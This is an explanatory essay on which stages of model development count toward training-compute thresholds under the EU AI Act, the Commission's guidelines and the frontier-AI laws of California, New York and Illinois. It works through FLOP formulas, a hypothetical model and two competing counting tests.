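# Which computation counts toward training-compute thresholds in AI law

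## Training compute and the thresholds that depend on it

Several AI laws place extra duties on developers that use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations to train a model, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous capabilities. Developers that stay under that number are mostly exempt from these duties. The fixed number is called a training-compute threshold, and the total that a regulator compares with it is the model's training compute.

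Developers build a model in several stages, often with the help of other models, so its total training compute depends on which stages are counted. A counting rule specifies which stages to include. A developer and a regulator who agree on every fact about a model's history can still reach totals on opposite sides of a threshold if they use different counting rules.

### How developers make a model

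Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single A100 would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and take about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

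A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input text to predict how the text continues. The computer processes the text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

Pre-training is the first large training run. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of varied text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Most of a model's general abilities come from this stage. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions.

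In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, known as rollouts. A scoring procedure, such as a second model or a program that checks solutions to maths problems, grades them, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the rollouts takes computation, as does training on them, and the developer may train on only part of what the model generated. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training.

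Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Developers can generate much more of it than they keep. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. If a student learns only from text that its teacher wrote, that text is synthetic data and the training is also distillation.

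### Where 6PD and 2PD come from

Two short formulas convert a description of a training run into FLOP. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, they are:

- Training: C ≈ 6 × P × D
- Generating text: C ≈ 2 × P × D

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with P parameters, a forward pass, which runs the model over a text to get its predictions, takes about 2P operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and added that the backward pass, which training also requires, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

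*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, gives the layer-by-layer derivation of the factor of two for the backward pass. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, and its forward pass takes 12 operations. The backward pass needs two more products of 12 operations each, one to carry the error signal back to the preceding layer and one to compute the correction for each parameter. The total is 36 operations, or six per parameter. Applying the corrections is a separate step that adds negligible arithmetic, according to *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on software for training models.

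When a model only generates text, its parameters don't change, so there is no backward pass. The computation is then 2PD operations, where D is now the number of tokens the model processes. Generating a token therefore takes a third of the computation needed to train on it. The same operation counts per token apply after pre-training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass in its reinforcement-learning runs.

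D counts every token processed, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters and only 61 billion tokens of data. Its developer made 164 passes through the data, so D is about 10 trillion and the total compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the operations involve only those active parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore counts only active parameters in P.

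Both formulas also leave out some of the computation in attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This part grows with the length of the text instead of the number of parameters. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, its ratio to the 2P term is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). The omission is negligible for wide models on short texts, but not always for small models. In *ForgeTrain*, attention makes up 18.8% of the count for a model with half a billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

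The European Commission's guidelines cite the 2020 paper but seem to misstate its condition by comparing a twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Any model with a billion parameters passes that test at any text length now in use, so it excludes nothing. The mistake does little harm for the large models that matter most to regulators, because the formula's error is small compared with the differences that counting rules produce.

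### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators would like to regulate models according to the harm they could do, and to know about that harm before release. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deployment. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, once it has chosen P and D, and it has good reason to do so because training is expensive.

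Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A compute threshold is also hard to game, because with a given method, using less compute generally produces a weaker model. And because more compute costs more money, a threshold keeps small firms out of scope. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates assume a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and they cover only the final large training run, not staff or experiments.

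Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to capability. The evidence for that link starts with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when developers divide compute well between model size and data, loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. The relation was regular enough to extrapolate, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks.

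Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. He suggests that such methods might allow 10^24 FLOP of training to do what would otherwise take 10^26. He offers these figures as an illustration, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Erben and colleagues also accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened,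 but they would keep compute as the measure, arguing that every other measure available before deployment does worse. That seems a fair defence of compute as a first filter, but it would be a poor defence of a rule that judged how dangerous a model is by its compute total alone.

### The thresholds

The lowest of the three main thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. It is an indicative test for whether a model is "general-purpose", and it applies only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, among other things. The test allows exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. An earlier consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according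 to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission said it raised the threshold because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups or research non-profits, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The Act itself sets the second threshold, 10^25. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. According to the Commission's published answers on the guidelines, a provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

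The third, 10^26, entered regulation with US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on training runs above that size. Ansari lists the order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force. California and New York have since put training-compute thresholds into state law. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

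The thresholds in proposed international treaties vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify thresholds above which training runs would be banned outright, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One of the four also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so its drafters had to decide where post-training begins.

### Why a threshold needs a counting rule

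AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, shows how much compute totals can differ between counting rules. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, and it then learned from the result. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11. For the same program, a rule that counts only the training yields a total more than five hundred times smaller than a rule that counts both.

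For language models, the compute used after pre-training was long too small to worry about. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended counting only pre-training, although the text of the EU Act covers more. A year later, Erben and colleagues estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. They said they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, and they found no scientific consensus on which computation belongs in the total.

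A factor-of-two disagreement over how to count compute decides whether the duties apply to a developer whose model is near the threshold. It matters less to a regulator following the industry as a whole, because the largest training runs grow about fourfold every year and a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. Heim and Koessler cite this growth to argue that the choice between measurement methods hardly matters, but they treat the question of which stages to include as important. The counting rule can also change behaviour. If it excludes the compute used to generate text, a developer close to a threshold has a reason to use more compute for generation and less for training.

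### A hypothetical model

Counting rules can be compared numerically using a hypothetical model. Its developer pre-trains it partly on text generated by a larger teacher model and then improves it by reinforcement learning.

| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 500 billion active parameters |
| Pre-training | 20 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | The model generates 20 trillion tokens, and the developer updates it on 5 trillion of them |
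| Teacher | 1 trillion active parameters, with 50 trillion tokens of training |
| Synthetic data | The teacher generates 7.5 trillion tokens; the developer keeps a tenth (0.75 trillion) as part of the 20 trillion pre-training tokens |

Pre-training alone takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than one and a half times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. This includes the compute used to train on the 0.75 trillion synthetic tokens, but not the compute the teacher model used to generate them. The total is already well past 10^25 FLOP but 4 × 10^25 short of 10^26. Whether the model reaches that higher threshold depends on how much of the remaining computation in the table a counting rule includes.

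## What the laws and official guidance say about counting

In the EU, the rule for counting training compute is a short phrase in the AI Act, with a longer explanation in the Act's preamble and a detailed but non-binding annex from the European Commission. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same one-sentence rule, without a comparable annex. Both the European and American texts cover pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They differ most on synthetic data, which only the EU texts mention.

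### The EU AI Act

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's guidelines quote the article as basing the presumption on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". "Cumulative" implies that a provider must add up the computation from several stages, but the article does not list them.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the total includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties of their own.

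The recital's examples don't include reinforcement learning, but the list is not exhaustive, and developers use reinforcement learning to enhance capabilities. Safety training is harder to classify, because a developer that fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests could argue that it meant to restrict the model, and that a test based on intention therefore excludes the computation. However, the recital lists fine-tuning without making that distinction, and the Commission's guidelines count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its purpose.

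The words about deployment are also unclear, because developers often keep training a model after releasing it. On a strict reading, the total would stop growing at release. But the recital uses the word "includes", so the total may also cover work after deployment. The Commission treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. It expects a provider whose initial estimate is below 10^25 to keep monitoring compute throughout that lifecycle and to notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold, even after release.

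Recital 111 does not distinguish synthetic data that a developer keeps private from synthetic data that anyone can download. It also does not mention the training of a teacher model or the computation used for a developer's failed experiments.

### The legal status of the guidelines

The Commission addressed most of these questions in its guidelines of 18 July 2025, which it issued as an annex to a communication approving their content in draft. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

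The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the timetable for the duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A provider may therefore use a different counting rule, but at its own risk. If its total is below 10^25 and the Commission's is above, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider for failing to notify. The provider would then have to persuade the Court that the Commission had misread the Act. The Court might also decide that the guidelines leave out too much. For example, they exempt computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission added this exemption, which is not in recital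 111, because a provider may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. That reason seems sensible.

The guidelines could also change without an amendment to the Act. The Commission says it will review them when experience, technology, the market or court rulings require it, and that it may amend or withdraw them. In May 2026, the official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version.

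### The two EU measures

The guidelines use "training compute" for two quantities. The narrow one is the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which providers compare with 10^23 to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The wide one is the cumulative training compute of Article 51(2), which as a general rule covers all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Providers compare it with 10^25 to decide whether the model poses systemic risk.

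Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A private model with 200 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens of text for the project, which takes another 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The wide measure counts both, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But the test for a general-purpose model uses the narrow measure, which leaves out the compute used to generate text, so the total is 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the model stays below the 10^23 threshold.

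The Commission doesn't explain why it chose two measures, but simplicity may be one reason. The guidelines say that the conditions for applying the rules on general-purpose models should be simple to check because many developers must check them. The narrow measure also matches the way the Commission arrived at 10^23. It estimated the compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, six from parameter and token counts and two from the hours that chips had run. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and none has a separate entry for generating synthetic data. A provider that added such computation would be comparing its total with a threshold based on a different calculation.

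A model could in principle fall below 10^23 on the narrow measure and above 10^25 on the wide one. The wide total would have to be more than a hundred times the narrow one, for example because the developer generated an enormous amount of private data and discarded nearly all of it. No ordinary language model comes close to that ratio, although AlphaGo Zero's was above five hundred. The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, but a model below 10^23 could still be covered because that test is only indicative. The Commission can treat such a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

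For the wide measure, the guidelines add specific instructions to the general rule. A provider must count the generation of private synthetic data, including any text that it discarded. It must also count the earlier training of any weights that it merged into the model or used as a starting point. It need not count:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
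- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it
- the training of a parent model used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- repeated calculations that a developer performs to save memory

The Commission warns that this list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. The list of inclusions does not name reinforcement learning, although the exemption for reward models makes sense only if the Commission had it in mind. Updates to the model during reinforcement learning count under both measures because they are parameter updates. Generating rollouts counts under the wide measure because it contributes to capabilities, but the guidelines do not say whether it contributes "directly" enough for the narrow one.

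### American thresholds before 2025

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations but did not list the stages of training to include. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois law mirrors this threshold. The January 2025 US export rule on model weights, since rescinded, used the same figure.

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, also started with a threshold of 10^26. It had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model, above which the result would have counted as a new covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*.

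### California's counting sentence

A year later, California enacted a successor, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

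SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A developer could do part of its training in integer (whole-number) arithmetic, and SB 53 counts those operations. Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally regardless of its floating-point precision, but they do not mention integers.

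The next paragraph of SB 53 specifies what the total "shall include". It lists "computing for the original training run" and computing for three kinds of later work on "a preceding foundation model": fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". A May 2026 copy of the codified law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has the same wording.

This settles one question that Executive Order 14110 left open. A developer cannot stop counting at the end of pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. Reinforcement learning appears by name, and the phrase "computing for" is broad enough to cover rollouts as well as parameter updates, because reinforcement learning involves generating answers.

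Planned computation also counts. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" the necessary computing power. Suppose a developer expects pre-training to take 8 × 10^25 operations and plans another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Its intended total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the definition seems to cover it from the start of pre-training. Similarly, under the EU rules, the Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins.

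SB 53 does not define "original training run" or "material", so it is unclear whether the total includes a run that the developer abandoned and restarted. The sentence on what counts also does not mention evaluations, training reward models or teacher models, or generating synthetic data.

### Is California's list exhaustive?

Whether synthetic data counts in California depends partly on the words "shall include" in SB 53's counting sentence. Courts usually read "include" as introducing a partial list, and the rest of SB 53 supports that reading. Where its drafters wanted a complete definition, they wrote "means", often followed by "all of the following" or "any of the following". The counting sentence contains neither phrase, so the natural reading is that the listed stages must count and others may.

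The list serves a purpose even if it is incomplete. "Trained using" could have meant the pre-training run alone, and the list rules that out by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It was not obvious to everyone that these count as training.

Still, an incomplete list does not automatically include synthetic data. Any further item has to fit the main definition, which refers to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power". One argument for including synthetic data is that the developer generated it only to train the model, so the computation was part of what training required. But developers also use computers to collect, filter and deduplicate web pages, and people don't ordinarily describe that as computing power used to train the model. Generating text with a different model looks more like preparing data than like training.

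The listed items also all act on the model's weights. Pre-training creates them, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them. When a list ends with general words such as "other material modifications", courts often limit those words to things of the same kind as the specific items before them. Generating a data set doesn't change the weights of the model that will be trained on it, so it is hard to call this a modification of a foundation model.

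Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation alongside training and fine-tuning, was already law when California's legislators wrote SB 53. They included the original training run and fine-tuning but not synthetic data generation. This is weak evidence that SB 53 excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data, since nothing in it shows that the legislators compared the two texts.

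The purpose of SB 53 could support either a broader or a narrower count. Its findings call for legislation that tracks the frontier of AI research, and a developer that moves computation from training to data generation may end up with an equally capable model. But a narrower count is favoured by all three considerations that the law instructs California's Department of Technology to take into account when it reviews the definitions: whether developers can apply them before training starts, whether they are simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

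The list is probably not exhaustive, but SB 53 probably does not count the computation a separate model uses to generate synthetic data. Whether the law applies to the hypothetical model in the previous section depends on this question. Pre-training, reinforcement-learning updates and rollouts come to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and generating the teacher's text adds 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The developer could defend leaving out the computation used to generate the text, but would be unwise to treat the question as settled.

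The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. It must follow any federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The department cannot change the counting sentence itself, because that would take a new act of the Legislature.

### New York

New York adopted the same sentence on counting when it replaced its earlier definition of a frontier model. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version on the New York State Senate's website defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included models distilled from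 a frontier model, but the later amendment removed that part.

That definition specified how much computation brought a model under the Act but not which stages to count. Its cost condition might also have been stricter than its operation threshold. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. At that price, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, so a model just past the operation threshold would have fallen outside the definition.

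Hochul negotiated changes with legislators before signing the original Act, and she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The original Act was due to take effect ninety days after becoming law, so its definition would have been in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the Act to 1 January 2027.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one modelled on California's. The definition of a frontier model and the counting sentence match SB 53 word for word. The amendment drops the cost condition and, like California's law, uses a $500 million revenue test to determine which large developers have additional duties. The arguments about "shall include" therefore apply in New York too, although New York's courts could resolve them differently.

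New York differs in having a regulator that could answer the question. The amended Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt implementing rules "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad. The office could probably issue a rule on whether to count synthetic data or abandoned runs, if the rule were consistent with the statutory sentence. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. The regulations it can adopt concern which federal incident-reporting standards can replace the state's own.

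### Illinois and other American proposals

Illinois became the third state to use the sentence when its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Section 5 defines a frontier model using the same 10^26 figure and the same words about the original training run and later changes. An earlier draft also covered outsiders who modify a company's model, but legislators removed that passage in May.

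Lawyers' summaries can leave out details of the counting sentence. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the count as covering the original training run and any material modifications to a preceding foundation model. This summary is fair but omits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so someone who read only the summary might think a developer must show that a round of reinforcement learning was "material" before counting it. The statute lists reinforcement learning by name, and "material" describes the other modifications that follow it.

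The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish their risk frameworks and arrange independent audits. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report each year on developments relevant to the law and may recommend changes. This is a slower way to clarify the definition than New York's rulemaking power, and the law does not specifically require the agency to review the sentence on which computation counts.

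Other proposals have not adopted the sentence. Another Illinois General Assembly bill, which would limit developers' liability, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. Meeting either condition would be enough, because the bill uses "or" where New York's original text used "and". The bill does not specify which stages count towards the operations.

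Federal action could displace the state rules altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI, including an executive order by President Trump. If Congress adopted a threshold, its counting rule might replace the sentence on counting that the two state laws share, or California might copy the federal rule after the Department of Technology's annual review.

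### The texts compared

The table shows how each text treats the main activities. "Included" and "excluded" mean the text states or clearly implies this, and "silent" means it leaves the question open. For the Commission's guidelines, "excluded" means a provider need not count the computation. The "three states" are California, New York under the amended RAISE Act, and Illinois. The table omits New York's original definition and Executive Order 14110 because neither lists any stages.

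| Activity | AI Act and recital 111 | Commission guidelines, wide measure (10^25) | Commission guidelines, narrow measure (10^23) | Three states (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Parameter updates in reinforcement learning | Included, under the general words | Included | Included | Included |
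| Generating rollouts | Included, under the general words | Included, under the general rule | Silent | Included, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included | Included, with discarded data | Excluded by implication | Silent |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Included, with no exception for public data | Excluded | Excluded by implication | Silent |
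| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Silent | Included | Silent | Included for the developer's own models; unclear for others' |
| Training a teacher model | Silent | Excluded | Excluded by implication | Silent |
| Training reward models | Silent | Excluded | Excluded by implication | Silent |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) | Silent | Excluded | Excluded by implication | Silent |
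| Research that helps only through what people learn | Silent | Excluded | Excluded by implication | Silent |

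## Two tests for deciding what counts

The table above covers only activities that people have already asked about, so a developer using a new training method needs a general test. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrow test in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, and the European Commission chose a wide one for the 10^25 threshold. The two tests give the same result for pre-training, fine-tuning and most experiments, and differ mainly on the computation used to prepare training data.

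### The narrow test

Erben and colleagues would have a developer ask two questions about any doubtful computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs, specific to this model, that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Otherwise it doesn't.

The first question covers ordinary training at every stage, even when the developer freezes some of the parameters. The second covers computation that produces data for the training loop but doesn't itself change any weights. The main example is AlphaGo Zero's search before each move, which relied on the network's current predictions and produced positions that would have been much less useful for training a different network.

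The second question is needed because data can be reused. A developer can train ten models on one stored data set, so there is no obvious way to decide which model's total should include the computation used to prepare it. If data is useful only at one moment in one model's training, the computation used to produce it clearly belongs in that model's total.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model has 30 trillion tokens of web text and wants to keep the best two thirds. If a separate model with 10 billion parameters scores the text in advance, the scoring takes 2 × 10^10 × (3 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The narrow test leaves this out as data preparation. If the developer instead uses the half-trained model to pick the text that is hardest for it, the scoring takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and all of it counts. Erben and colleagues list this method, known as active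 learning, among their examples. But the list of hard documents might also help train a similar model, and they don't say how much reuse would exclude a computation from the total.

They describe their approach as including computation by default. In practice it excludes computation by default, because a method that fits neither question doesn't count, however much it improves the model.

### The wide test

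The wide test is the Commission's general rule that any computation that contributes to the model's capabilities counts. The Commission argues that the relevant activities are too varied, and change too quickly, for an exhaustive list. In the example above, even the scoring by the small separate model seems to count, since better data improves the model and the Commission doesn't mention filtering in any of its exclusions.

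Taken literally, the rule sets no clear limit on which computation counts. Search engines helped to find the training data, and earlier models may have helped engineers write the training code, so their computation could count too. The Commission therefore needs its list of exclusions, and a provider trying to understand the rule will spend most of its time on that list.

The Commission did use the core of the narrow test for the 10^23 threshold, where it counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This matches the wording of Erben and colleagues, who were among the experts advising the Commission. But they meant it for the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission did not adopt their second question for either threshold.

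### Predictability, new methods and record-keeping

Developers plan training runs long in advance, so changing the counting rule midway can be expensive. Erben and colleagues give the example of a provider that relies on a proprietary method outside the current definition and plans its release without the systemic-risk duties. That plan fails if the regulator redefines the total before release. Two yes-or-no questions give developers more certainty than the word "contributed", especially as the Commission warns that its exclusions may change.

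The wide test works better for new methods. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, describes how the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate whole training environments, including tasks, tools and scoring rubrics. A developer can reuse such environments for its next model, so the narrow test probably excludes the compute used to generate them. The wide test includes it, at least if the developer keeps the environments private.

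The record-keeping burden is harder to compare. A developer can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, hours of use and utilisation, but this gives a single total for everything the chips did. To leave something out, the developer has to log it separately or run it on other machines. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding specific techniques, which is an argument against both the Commission's exclusions and their own test. The wide test has a different problem, because a developer that generated data with another company's model may be unable to find out how many operations that took.

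For the 10^25 threshold, the wide test seems better. A company that can pay for a run of that size can usually afford to keep the records, and smaller developers only have to apply the simpler measure at 10^23.

In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, proposes principles for measuring compute but no general test. Under these principles, separately trained models that a developer joins and then trains together count as one model, and all the computation involved counts toward its total. A chat model and a separately trained safety filter remain two models, even if they work together in one product. A developer may use approximations that change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in each period, for example every six months. The brief has no rule on synthetic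 data, the issue on which the two EU tests differ most.

### Six hard cases

The hypothetical model's pre-training and reinforcement learning, including rollouts, came to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose its developer also did the following:

| Activity | FLOP | Narrow test | Wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trial runs, each training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Excluded | Excluded |
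| An abandoned branch that repeated the last tenth of pre-training with different data | 6 × 10^24 | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Evaluations of 50 checkpoints, using 10 billion tokens for each | 5 × 10^23 | Excluded | Excluded if purely diagnostic |
| Safety fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | Included | Included |
| Recomputed activations throughout pre-training | 2 × 10^25 | Excluded by the 6PD formula | Excluded |
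| Answers to users, at a trillion tokens a day for 100 days | 10^26 | Excluded | Excluded by implication |

A developer this close to 10^26 would cross the threshold by counting any one of the trial runs, the abandoned branch or the recomputed activations. Counting both the evaluations and the safety training would still leave it below the threshold.

### Experiments and abandoned branches

The Commission excludes computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". This is an exception to its general rule, because experiments contribute to the final model's capabilities, which is why developers pay for them.

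Erben and colleagues justify the same exclusion by comparing a developer's experiments to earlier research, which also helps later models without adding to their totals. The comparison is imperfect because a company can keep its results secret, but the lessons usually help more than one model, and nobody has a good way to divide the compute used for experiments among all the models that benefit. Counting experiments would also give a developer that discovered something itself a higher total than one that read about it.

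The EU AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, proposed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which may follow smaller experimental runs. Developers often generate synthetic data before the large run, and the Commission counts the computation used to generate that data if the data is private. A regulator that counted only from the start of the large run would miss this computation.

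The word "humans" may make the exemption too narrow. Suppose a program launches the 1,000 trial runs, compares the results and sets the learning rate for the final run, and nobody reads the output. The computation and the benefit are the same as before, but no human has learnt anything, so on a literal reading the exemption no longer applies. The Commission probably didn't intend that. The narrow test avoids the problem because it depends on what passes into the training loop, and a learning rate is neither a weight update nor training data made from the model's current state.

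The Commission doesn't mention abandoned branches by name, but its exemption for human lessons seems to cover most of them. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That reasoning works well for a failed branch, because when training becomes unstable and the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint, nothing from the failed stretch survives in the weights.

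It works less well when a developer trains several branches and releases the best one. The losing branches helped to produce a better model because they gave the developer a choice. The Commission accepts this argument for private synthetic data, where a provider must count discarded samples because they were necessary for selecting the good ones. Discarded branches seem no different. Counting every branch in full would exaggerate the model's capabilities, since picking the best of four branches improves a model far less than training it four times as long, but counting discarded samples in full has the same problem.

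### Evaluations and safety training

The Commission's exemption for "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations and red-teaming, makes sense for a test that only measures a finished model. Counting the compute used for such tests would also be unwise, because it would give developers a reason to test less.

An evaluation that helps a developer choose which checkpoint to release is not purely diagnostic, because the choice makes the released model better. The exemption for human lessons might apply if a person reads the scores and chooses, but neither exemption clearly fits if a program chooses automatically. The narrow test excludes the evaluation either way, because the results never enter a gradient calculation (the step that works out how to change the weights). The disagreement has little practical effect at present. In the example, evaluating all 50 checkpoints takes less than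 1% of pre-training compute.

Red-teaming can become part of training, though. If a developer searches for prompts that defeat the current model and then trains on them, the search creates training inputs that depend on the model's state, so both the search and the training count under the narrow test. The search should also count under the wide test because it isn't purely diagnostic.

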